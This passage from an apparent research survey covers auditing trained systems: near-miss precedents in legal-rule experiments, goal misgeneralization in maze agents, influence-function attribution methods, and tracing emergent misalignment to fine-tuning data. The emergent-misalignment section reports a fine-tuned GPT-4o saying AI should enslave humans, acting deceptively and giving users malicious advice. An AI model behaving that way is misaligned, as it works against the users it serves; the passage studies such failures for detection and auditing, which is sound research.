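| 50,000 cases, near misses | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Networks trained on the small ordinary set did no better than a coin toss on the distance test. On the age test they did worse than a program that refuses everyone, which would score 57.5%. Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little. Near misses helped far more. With the small set, though, they lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by about three points, so an auditor who used that test to choose between the two small-data networks would pick the wrong one.

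A simpler version of the benefit had only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant features. The same kinds of network learned both conditions almost perfectly, even from ordinary refusals. They could therefore represent the conditions they had missed in the full version, where little in the training data required learning them.

### The precedents that were missing

The result model of precedent explains why the ordinary refusals were weak precedents. Each of the six conditions counts as a factor that favours a grant. Refusing an applicant who has only two factors forces a refusal only for people with no factors beyond those two, which covers 4 of the 64 possible combinations. Refusing a near miss, who has five factors, forces a refusal for all 32 combinations that fail the same condition. Six near misses, one for each condition, and a single grant would settle all 64 combinations.

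Under the replication's sampling rules, 1,200 ordinary refusals include on average about one that fails only the distance condition and one or two that fail only the age condition. The near-miss set has 200 of each. If the ordinary set contains even one such distance refusal, the case base forces the right answer for every applicant who lives at the wrong distance. A network that grants one of them the benefit then contradicts a precedent, however rare that precedent was in training. If the set has no such refusal, the grant is a hard case, and the auditor can only argue about whether distance matters.

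This works only if somebody has described the cases by whether the distance suits the type of patient, which is the condition the network failed to learn. Raw mileage cannot replace that description, because a longer distance favours a grant for out-patients but counts against one for in-patients. If shorter distances are treated as favouring a grant, a grant for visiting an out-patient from 70 miles away wrongly forces a grant for visiting one from 30 miles away. Treating longer distances as favourable causes the same error with in-patients.

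An experiment on Dutch tort law, which determines when people must repair damage they have caused, gave a similar result with a real rule instead of an invented one. Steging and colleagues reduced the law to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases, 112 of them with a duty to repair. The duty requires, among other things, that the act be imputable to the person, either because it was their fault or because law or common opinion makes them answerable for its cause.

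Networks trained on all the possible cases reached or came close to 100% accuracy. Networks trained on 500 examples, about 35% of the possible cases, scored 98 to 99% on ordinary tests. The researchers then tested the networks on 128 cases in which everything except imputability was settled. They report that the networks with three hidden layers wrongly imputed the act in 87.5% of the cases where it was not imputable. They took this figure from the networks' average output on those cases, which was 0.875 when it should have been 0. However, the accuracies they report for the same test, 91 to 94%, imply an error rate on those cases between about a half and three-quarters. Either way, the networks had largely ignored a condition of the law. This was not apparent from the overall accuracy, which was above 90% even on this test because only 16 of the 128 cases were not imputable.

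Near misses were scarce here too. Of the 912 cases without a duty to repair, only those 16 fail on imputability alone, so a training sample with 250 cases without a duty would contain about four of them. It would contain about 15 that fail only because the act was lawful, and the networks learned the unlawfulness condition better than imputability.

### Other ways of looking for the missing condition

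*Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) looked for missing conditions in the benefit networks by listing the most influential features instead of using a dedicated test. It used SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, the SHAP scores revealed the problem. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 most influential features, and distance scored about as low as the irrelevant ones.

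With 50,000 ordinary cases, the scores no longer gave a warning. Distance and patient type scored high, as they should, but the network used them incorrectly and still got more than a third of the distance test wrong. This matters for the argument game that takes its preferences between dimensions from SHAP scores, because a model with an unsound rule can still produce a sensible-looking ranking of features.

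*Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) reviews other researchers' tests of different learning methods on the benefit data. HeRo, a program that learns rules with exceptions, produced an accurate theory that left out the contributions. A search for statistical associations had trouble with distance and patient type. The methods missed different conditions, as one would expect if several rules fit the data and each method's inductive bias selects one.

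Two of these projects come close to argument from precedent. In argument-based machine learning, an expert explains the correct outcome of a case that the program has misclassified, and the program must then take the explanation into account. After explanations of six cases, it had learned a highly accurate set of rules whose only flaw was a slightly wrong distance threshold. The expert in that experiment gave reasons for the outcomes, which labelled examples lack. In the other project, PADUA, two parties debated each case by citing patterns found in the data, distinguishing the other side's patterns and offering counterexamples. PADUA classified the cases accurately, even when some of the data were wrong. But its debates served to decide the cases, and nobody used them to find out what a separate network had learned.

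The Groningen researchers have since applied their own method to the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated cases from a model that legal experts built. The model groups 32 factors under five issues, and a violation requires all five. They measured performance with a correlation score on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

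Networks trained on 5,000 ordinary cases scored 99.5 overall but 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complex issues. Training on non-violation cases that failed only one issue raised these two scores to 98.3 and 99.1, and the overall score rose slightly. The advantage was largest with small training sets. It persisted when some facts were missing, and on the tests of individual issues it usually lasted until about 40% of the facts in the training data were wrong. Real case files seldom contain that many errors, but these errors were random. The experiment did not test repeated mistakes, which courts and labellers are more likely to make.

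Steging and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that they had the complete rule, and anyone who has it can decide cases without the network. Their method is more useful where experts know some conditions but cannot write down the whole rule. It will then find where the network failed to learn the conditions the experts know.

### Mazes with a controlled share of separating cases

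The maze experiments vary how rare the separating cases are and measure what the agents do instead of pursuing the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the games with cheese in the corner and cheese on a dish, and a more complicated game in which an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests for reward. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys it cannot use.

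The researchers varied the share of separating mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents on no separating mazes and on only separating mazes. They tested each agent on 256 separating mazes and scored it on both the right goal and the wrong one. Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes with few separating cases scored poorly on the right goal and well on the wrong one. This result is better evidence of goal misgeneralization than a low score on the right goal alone, which could mean that the agents were unable to navigate the mazes.

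The experiments compared drawing training mazes at random with two methods that choose them by regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return. Prioritized level replay keeps a stock of the mazes with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes random edits to the stocked mazes, though in the main experiments these edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a separating one.

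In theory, training to minimize the worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralization. The agent can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε on any mixture of mazes, including one made up entirely of separating cases. The guarantee covers only the kinds of maze that the training method can choose from.

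In practice, the regret-based methods needed far fewer separating cases than random drawing did. With cheese in the corner, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of the mazes were separating, whereas random drawing needed about 10%. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return, generalized well in all three games at every share of separating cases above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. The exact calculation required a program that could solve each maze, and designers will rarely have an equivalent for a realistic task.

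Like Bench-Capon's near misses, the regret-based methods make the informative cases common enough to affect training. Bench-Capon, however, had to know the conditions in order to generate refusals that failed only one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method did not require anyone to know that a system might learn to seek the corner instead of the cheese, but it did require a reward that was correct in the rare mazes where the cheese was not in the corner. An auditor could look for clues to the wrong goal in the mazes that such a program selects, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try this.

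### Reading the rule from a decision tree

If a system's rule is short enough to read, an auditor may not need separating cases to suspect that it is wrong. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which directly trains a decision tree as the agent's policy, so an auditor who reads the tree is reading the rule the agent follows. The more common approach trains a neural network first and then fits a tree to its behaviour, but the tree may behave differently from the network. In one game with lava, the network's average return was 0.76, while that of a small tree fitted to it was 0.46. An auditor who read that tree would not be reading the network's rule.

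The case study uses DistShift, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The SYMPOL agent solved the task consistently, but its tree had no rule for seeking the goal. It contained little more than two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which in this grid amounts to following the wall, and do not step into lava.

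The researchers then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they had expected from the tree. Neural networks trained on the same grid failed in the same way. A new tree trained with random positions included a rule for recognizing the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the changed grids. Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), presents the same case study and adds no further cases.

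This is the most direct evidence so far that a person can find a wrong rule before seeing it fail. But it is a single example, chosen by researchers who knew that DistShift was designed to test for misgeneralization. They did not ask other people to read trees from agents with and without faults, so nobody knows how often a reader would miss a fault or see one that isn't there. The label "goal misgeneralization" is also debatable, because an agent that gets stuck has lost its capability, whereas the agents in the cheese mazes ran efficiently to the wrong place.

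Readable trees are not available for every task either. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, and in a simulated moon landing the tree scored −57 while a neural network scored 241. Where a tree does work, it gives an auditor the rule itself, which precedents cannot. Precedents could still show how little of that rule the training had tested. In DistShift, every training run took place in the same grid, so an opponent could distinguish all of them from any case in which the goal had moved.

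### An experiment with auditors

None of these researchers gave an auditor an argument from precedent and asked the auditor what the system had learned. Much of the material for such an experiment exists, because Steging and colleagues have published their datasets and the code that generates them.

The experimenter would first need networks that look alike on ordinary tests but have learned different rules. One way to get them is to mix in just enough near misses that some training runs learn the distance condition and others miss it. All the networks would then share one case base and differ only in their random starting weights. This would be better than comparing networks trained on ordinary refusals with networks trained on near misses, because those two groups would have different case bases, and an auditor might guess which network was sound just by noticing the near misses among the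 cited cases.

Each auditor would judge several networks, some sound and some not. One group would see only the applicants and the networks' decisions. A second would also see the cited precedents, and a third would see the full exchange, with distinctions and replies. A fourth would get SHAP scores instead. A fifth would read exchanges built on randomly chosen precedents, to check whether auditors respond to the content of the argument or just its form.

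The choice of decisions the auditor reads matters as much as the explanations. A network that is 99.8% accurate is wrong on about one in 500 ordinary cases, so an auditor who reads 50 decisions has only about a 10% chance of seeing a mistake. The experimenter should therefore add hypothetical applicants, made by changing one feature of a granted case at a time. Every feature should be changed, relevant or not, because changing only the distance would reveal the answer to the auditor.

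Auditors would also need to know something about the intended rule. Nobody would guess from common sense that the spouse of an out-patient must live at least 50 miles away, so an auditor without the written policy has no reason to object when the network ignores distance. But an auditor with the full policy can check each decision without any precedents. The experimenter could give some auditors the whole policy and others only part of it, and see whether the arguments help the second group notice a condition they were not told about.

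At the end, each auditor would say which condition, if any, the network had failed to learn, and predict its decisions on the dedicated test sets. The score should count false alarms about sound networks as well as faults found, because an auditor could catch every faulty network by calling all of them faulty. A better score from the group that read the full exchanges would show that the arguments helped people interpret the network's outputs, but not that the cited cases had caused those outputs.

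## Influence functions and other attribution methods, tested by retraining

An experimenter can test whether a training case caused an output by deleting the case, retraining the system and comparing the two outputs. Testing each of 50,000 cases this way would take 50,000 training runs. Training data attribution methods estimate the answer with less computation by scoring each training example for its contribution to an output. The best known is the influence function, which comes from 1970s work on how far one observation can shift a statistical estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

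### Giving one example slightly more weight

The derivation, which Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give in full, starts from a trained model. Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on training example *z*, a number that is high when the output is far from the label. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimize the average loss *J*(θ) over all *N* examples. Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε. The best weights become

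θ(ε) = argmin [ *J*(θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ) ].

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇*J*(θ(ε)) + ε ∇*L*(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0,

where the gradient ∇ lists the slopes with respect to all the weights. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the optimum moves:

*H* · dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ*).

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes how the average loss curves around θ*. Finally, let φ(θ) be the output under examination, such as the score a model gives to "go". By the chain rule,

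influence of *z* on φ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ*).

The last term is the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest, so the minus sign makes it the direction in which extra training on *z* pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move only a little in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving further would raise the loss on the other examples, and much further where the loss is nearly flat. The first term, ∇φ, measures how strongly the output responds to a change in each weight.

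A positive result means extra weight on *z* raises the output. Removing *z* amounts to setting ε to −1/*N*, so the predicted change is the influence divided by *N*, with its sign reversed. Some papers leave out the minus sign because they score removal directly.

If the model fits an example almost perfectly, the loss gradient on that example is close to zero, so the formula gives it almost no influence on any output. A landmark that forces hundreds of decisions in the result model can therefore have almost no influence on the network.

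### Approximations for large networks

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For an image network with 10 million weights, which is small by current standards, it has 100 trillion entries, and the formula requires its inverse.

The crudest remedy is to leave out the Hessian, as Garima Pruthi and colleagues did in TracIn (2020). TracIn compares the loss gradient of a training example with that of the new case at several points in training, then adds up the similarities.

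EK-FAC approximates the curvature. It ignores interactions between layers, and within each layer it replaces one huge matrix with the product of two small ones, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients passed back to it. It then corrects the estimated curvature along each direction. K-FAC is the same method without this correction. Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to study language models with up to 50 billion parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grosse's team found the scores depended largely on surface features of the text, with more abstract patterns appearing in larger models.

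TRAK, also from 2023, treats the trained network's output as a linear function of its weights. It then compresses the gradients by random projection and averages the scores over a few separately trained models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

Influence functions can be inaccurate even with an exact Hessian, because the derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training usually stops earlier, and a neural network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. A standard fix, called damping, adds a small constant to the curvature. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the damped formula no longer estimates the effect of retraining without an example. It comes closer to the effect of changing the finished model's loss on that example while keeping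 its weights and other outputs near their current values. They named this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, which can differ from how much training on that example shaped the model.

### What a retraining test measures

Deleting a single example often changes a network's output less than chance does, because the weights also depend on their random starting values and the order of the data. Most tests therefore delete many examples at once. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, compute for an output as follows:

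1. Draw 300 random subsets of the training data, each with 1% of the examples.
2. For each subset, retrain the model without it and record how the output changes.
3. Predict the same change by adding up the attribution scores of the removed examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 300 predictions and the 300 actual changes.

An LDS of 1 means the method ranked all the removals correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The name comes from datamodels, a compute-intensive method from 2022 that also retrains on many random subsets. The method fits a linear regression that predicts the output based on which examples were in the subset, and uses the coefficients as attribution scores.

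An auditor has reasons to doubt a method's scores even when its LDS is high. The LDS compares rankings, so a method can reach 1 while getting the size of every effect wrong. It also relies on sums of individual scores, which, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, lose some of the joint effects between examples. Suppose two training mazes are duplicates. Deleting either one may change nothing while deleting both changes a great deal, and no pair of individual scores can fit both results. Finally, the subsets are random, so the test checks the scores as a whole and may miss errors in the ten examples that an auditor reads.

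A second kind of test checks the examples that a method ranks highest. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 without these examples and compares the result with runs that leave out randomly chosen ones. This control is needed because training on less data can itself reduce performance. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses removal to study emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *RL-IF* (2026) applies the LDS to reinforcement learning.

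Bae's result left it unclear whether a more accurate Hessian would improve the scores. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, which they trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times per setting. More accurate Hessians generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian did best, and EK-FAC did only slightly better than K-FAC, which did worst. But the size of an error in the Hessian did not reliably predict how much it lowered the LDS. After ten passes through the data, the first simplification, which ignores the curvature of the network's own function, accounted for less than 4% of the total error in the Hessian but 72% of the total drop in LDS. The ranking of methods may differ in other networks, since Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the EK-FAC correction in their language models.

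### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to each training example's weight, without using the Hessian. Each training update depends on these weights, so the method applies the chain rule backwards from the output through every update. The derivative is exact even if training never reached a minimum. The underlying technique comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applies it to models with up to two billion parameters.

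EK-FAC and TRAK estimate how newly trained models would behave on average if the training data were different. MAGIC holds the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so it estimates how one particular model would have turned out. An auditor judging a single deployed system will usually want MAGIC's estimate.

MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation for each output as training the model does. For a single output of an image classifier, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, but their computation stays roughly constant as an auditor examines more outputs, while MAGIC's rises in proportion. Chen and colleagues' method, SPELL, reduces this computation by running the backward calculation on mixtures of outputs and reconstructing the individual scores. It used 50 backward passes for 500 outputs, but its scores were much less accurate.

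These experiments mostly use short training runs or fine-tuning. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half the training text came from the web, and half consisted of worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and code. The models trained on multiplying and then adding, but the test problems required the reverse order.

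| Experiment | Training | LDS of MAGIC | LDS of another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier | 0.96 | 0.25 (best earlier method) |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Fine-tuning of a 2-billion-parameter language model | 0.97 | About 0 (earlier methods) |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier | 0.91 | 0.34 (SPELL) |
| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a small language model | 0.995 | 0.39 (SPELL) |
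| Lee and colleagues | Small language model, whole run | 0.17–0.22 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Small language model, 100 steps at a time | 0.86–0.99 | About 0 (gradient similarity) |

The first four rows show results for removing 1% of the data. Predictions get worse as more data is removed, because the derivative describes only small changes. For the image classifier in the third row, the LDS fell to 0.78 when 5% was removed.

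Over the whole run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the backward calculation grew until 45% of the scores overflowed. Clipping kept the scores finite, but the LDS was then indistinguishable from chance. So MAGIC works well for auditing what a short stretch of training did, but nobody has shown that it works for a long run from beginning to end.

Lee and colleagues also scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings were almost unrelated across runs, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A block that strongly affected one run may have no effect in another, whereas in the result model the case base alone determines which decisions a precedent forces.

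Patterns for whole kinds of data did carry over. Worked examples and single facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data, and were equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. When the researchers removed all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Some of that effect may come from format, because the test problems were laid out like the worked examples.

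### What the top of the list contains

An auditor who reads the ten highest-scoring training examples needs to know whether they contain what the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by removing every sentence with a certain grammatical construction from a body of text, then training one language model on the full text and another on the remainder. They kept only the test sentences that the first model handled correctly and the second did not, since the first model had probably learned to handle these from the removed sentences. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the construction.

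For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30%, and for facts about the world it was at most 35%. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. BM25, a keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, found reflexives every time. It matched the best influence method on one other construction and did worse on the rest.

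A sentence without the construction can still be a correct answer. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". If a low percentage of the listed sentences contain the construction, the method may have chosen badly or the model may have learned indirectly, and an auditor who sees only the list can't tell which.

To get the percentages, the researchers took each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and subtracted its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". For reflexives, scores for the correct sentence alone were not enough. An auditor could likewise compare a training maze's influence on going to a bare corner with its influence on going to cheese elsewhere, but would first have to think of a pair of cases that separates the two behaviors.

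*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, tests attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and simple baselines that do no attribution were sometimes good enough. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others, and identifies redundant and distracting text as causes of poor attribution.

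### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with one another instead of testing them by retraining. Some of the methods use gradients, some the model's internal states, some a separate embedding model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning, and some a count of overlapping words. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models on each of five tasks and used every method to score 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

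One comparison tested how well one method's scores alone could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Between types, it exceeded 65% only when one method used embeddings and the other used word overlap. Embedding scores are therefore little better than guessing for predicting which document a gradient method would rank higher. The pattern was similar across models and tasks.

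Even these figures can overstate agreement. The researchers fitted a separate prediction rule for each test input that could have a negative slope, so a method that ranked every pair in reverse would count as perfectly predictable. This may be why they predicted the rankings of a Hessian-based method well from simpler gradient methods, even though the rank correlation between them was negligible.

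Schoenegger and Roth looked for the test inputs on which two methods agreed most about the five closest training examples. On those inputs, the lists from raw gradients and BM25 shared one example for the coding and fact-tracing tasks and two for the mathematics task. Switching between these methods would therefore change at least three of the five examples an auditor reads. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. Raw gradients and two of the other methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when the model's training data ended, though the two topics have little in common.

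This experiment involved no retraining, so it cannot show which list is right. The methods may also be right about different things, since two documents can have similar wording while only one of them affects the output. But the choice of method largely determines which cases an auditor argues about. If her conclusion depends on a few cited examples, she should check them against a list from another type of method, then remove them and retrain if that is feasible.

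### Influence and the precedents that judges cite

In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) trained networks on more than 8,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict which articles of the human rights convention the court would find breached. They used influence functions to estimate how much the training cases affected each new prediction, treated the influential cases as the network's "precedents", and checked whether the judges had relied on the same cases.

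The highest rank correlation was 0.18. The networks and the judges agreed mostly on precedents with the same outcome as the new case. For most other categories, the correlation was negligible or negative. Networks that predicted outcomes better did not agree more with the judges, which supports Prakken's objection that accurate predictions need not rest on the right reasons.

The networks may have relied on different cases than the judges did, or the influence estimates may have been wrong, and these two explanations have different consequences for an audit. The comparison is also imperfect because a judge cites only some of the relevant cases. Still, an auditor should not expect the influential cases to be the ones a lawyer would cite, even when the prediction is correct.

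### The same ten cases behind two predictions

A small constructed example shows what each approach can contribute. A linear model predicts whether going to a place in a maze will earn a reward. Each place has two features, cheese and corner. All ten training cases have cheese = 1, corner = 3 and a reward of 1. The corner value is larger to represent a feature that is easier to detect.

The model is a ridge regression without an intercept, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights. Writing *x* for the input (1, 3), the solution is

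*w* = 10*x* / (1 + 10 · (1² + 3²)) = (10/101) · (1, 3) ≈ (0.099, 0.297).

The prediction for a training case is 0.99, so the fit is nearly perfect. The penalty favors the feature with larger numbers, a simple inductive bias, and the model puts three times as much weight on the corner as on the cheese. If an agent goes wherever the prediction exceeds 0.5, it will run to a corner without cheese and ignore cheese in the middle of the maze.

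In this model, the influence formula reduces to (*q* · *x*) / 101² for a new input *q*. That gives 9/10,201 for a bare corner, (0, 3), and 1/10,201 for cheese alone, (1, 0).

| New place | Prediction | Influence of one training case | Cases to cite for going | Difference an opponent can raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner without cheese | 0.89 | 0.00088 | All ten | No cheese |
| Cheese outside a corner | 0.10 | 0.00010 | All ten | No corner |

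The influences are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the ten cases do far more to send the agent to the corner than to the cheese, which reflects what the model learned. But all ten have the same score, and each contains both cheese and corner, so an auditor can't tell from reading them which feature was responsible. Subtracting one influence from the other doesn't help, because the difference is also the same for all ten. The auditor sees the 9-to-1 ratio only after trying both separating cases, and the predictions on those cases, 0.89 and 0.10, already show it.

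Attribution measures how much each case matters to this model but does not name the relevant feature. Argument from precedent names features, which are the differences in the last column of the table, but does not use the model's weights. As in the earlier audit of the maze agent, the argument has the same form for both places. If the training input were (3, 1) instead of (1, 3), the model would seek the cheese, but the precedents and objections would not change.

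The example also shows that the size of a score can be misleading. Deleting all ten copies would lower the prediction for the bare corner from 0.89 to zero, about a hundred times the sum of their individual influences, which are 0.00088 each. Each copy's influence is small because the other nine would keep the prediction almost the same if only that copy were deleted.

Some attribution methods score parts of a training case rather than the whole. RepT, the method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), scores individual words. It compares how two texts are represented inside the model and how those representations would have to change to produce the given responses. The researchers mixed a small number of harmful examples into the fine-tuning data of three language models and checked whether each method could find them. With Llama 2, more than 99% of RepT's top ten were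 harmful examples, compared with 90% for the best gradient method and almost none for the standard influence function. However, planted examples differ obviously from the rest of the data, so they are easier to find than the causes of an unintended lesson in ordinary data. A highlighted phrase can also have several properties, and the auditor still has to choose among them.

The approaches also differ in what they need and what they cost.

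| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Contrast with opposing cases | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from precedent | Which cases support this decision, and which differences must its defender explain? | Training cases, outputs, and factors with their directions | Low; compares cases without using the network | Counterexamples and named differences | Gives the same argument for models with different rules; misses factors not on the list |
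| TracIn, EK-FAC, TRAK | Which examples would change this output if they had more or less weight? | Training data and model weights; several trained models for TRAK | Gradients for every training example, plus curvature for EK-FAC | Positive and negative scores, without reasons | Often predicts retraining poorly; rankings can differ from those of other methods |
| MAGIC | How would this output of this particular model change with slightly different data? | A training run that can be repeated exactly | Three to five training runs per output | Positive and negative scores, without reasons | Fails over long runs; rankings do not carry over to new runs |
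| Text similarity (BM25, embeddings) | Which examples resemble this one in wording or meaning? | Text only | Low | None | Ignores what the model learned; shared templates can mislead it |
| Removal and retraining | What changes when these cases are missing? | Training data and the full training procedure | At least one training run per set of cases | Comparison with random removal | Chance differences between runs can hide small effects; too expensive for every case |

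## Tracing unwanted behaviour in language models to training data

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the answers they want. Fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour on subjects that none of those examples mention. An auditor then has to find out which examples caused the change and what the model learned from them.

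### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, acted deceptively and gave users malicious advice. Betley, Warncke and colleagues analyse the effect further in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of that article (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to them.

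Each training example is equally a precedent for two rules, "write insecure code" and the broader "act against the user's interests". A philosophical question can separate them, because only the broader rule affects the answer. Betley's team also found that the insecure code did not cause misalignment when the examples gave a harmless reason for it, such as a lesson on computer security. That reason is the kind of fact a lawyer would use to distinguish a precedent.

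Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralization but is not a clear instance of it, because the training answers are bad, whereas every rewarded run in the mazes was correct. Also, a model that misbehaves in a fifth of its answers may not be competently pursuing any single goal.

### Which bad advice matters most

Paulo and colleagues asked whether some harmful examples contribute more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about careers, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and used a second language model to score the answers from 0 to 9. They counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned.

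To calculate influence scores, they contrasted answers that scored above the average for their question with answers that scored below it. Without this contrast, the highest influence scores might have gone to examples that taught the model to give advice or write English. They tested the influence scores by removing examples and retraining the model 12 times for each filter, with different starting values and data orders.

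| Career-advice examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% that a harmfulness classifier rated least harmful | About 47% |

Removing the 20% of the data that the classifier, WildGuard, rated most harmful made no significant difference. The contrast was larger when the researchers trained on small selections. One selection of 5% of the data led to misalignment in up to 60% of answers, and another in only 20%. They also divided the data into ten groups by influence and trained a model on each. Compared with a random group, the most influential group raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential lowered it by about the same amount.

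Part of this difference may come from how well the models learned the narrow task. Models trained on the 20% least influential examples gave bad advice on the training topic slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full data.

Rankings also differed between models. For advice about cars, most correlations between models' rankings were 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education some were negative. Removing examples chosen by another model's scores usually changed OLMo's behaviour less than removing those chosen by its own. An auditor therefore cannot use one list of leading cases for every model. Repeated runs of the same model agreed much better, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found near-zero correlations between arithmetic runs, and the agreement was perhaps higher here because the repeated runs all started from the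 same trained model.

Paulo and colleagues concede that the method "does not shed light on why these particular examples are more influential". They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to be more influential, but the correlations were only moderate, and choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

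An argument from precedent would have to supply the missing reason. The five ratings are dimensions in the sense used in AI and law, and the experiment suggests a way to test any such list. If the dimensions captured what the model had responded to, selecting training data by the right combination of them would work about as well as selecting it by influence. The five ratings did not pass this test, although they might if they were combined better.

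### Influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output in the influence formula with something easier to name. As a language model processes a text *x*, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations *a*(*x*). Researchers can often find a direction *v* along which these activations shift when a text has a certain trait, such as malice. Concept Influence sets

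φ = *v* · *a*(*x*)

and estimates how much each training example affected this quantity. The direction is meant to represent the trait itself, whatever words express it, whereas ordinary influence scores often depend on wording.

Directions commonly come from probes or sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that separates activations with the trait from those without it. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

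Kowal and colleagues also derive two cheaper approximations. Projection Difference compares the training answer *y* with the answer *y′* that the model already gives to the same prompt:

*v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y′*)].

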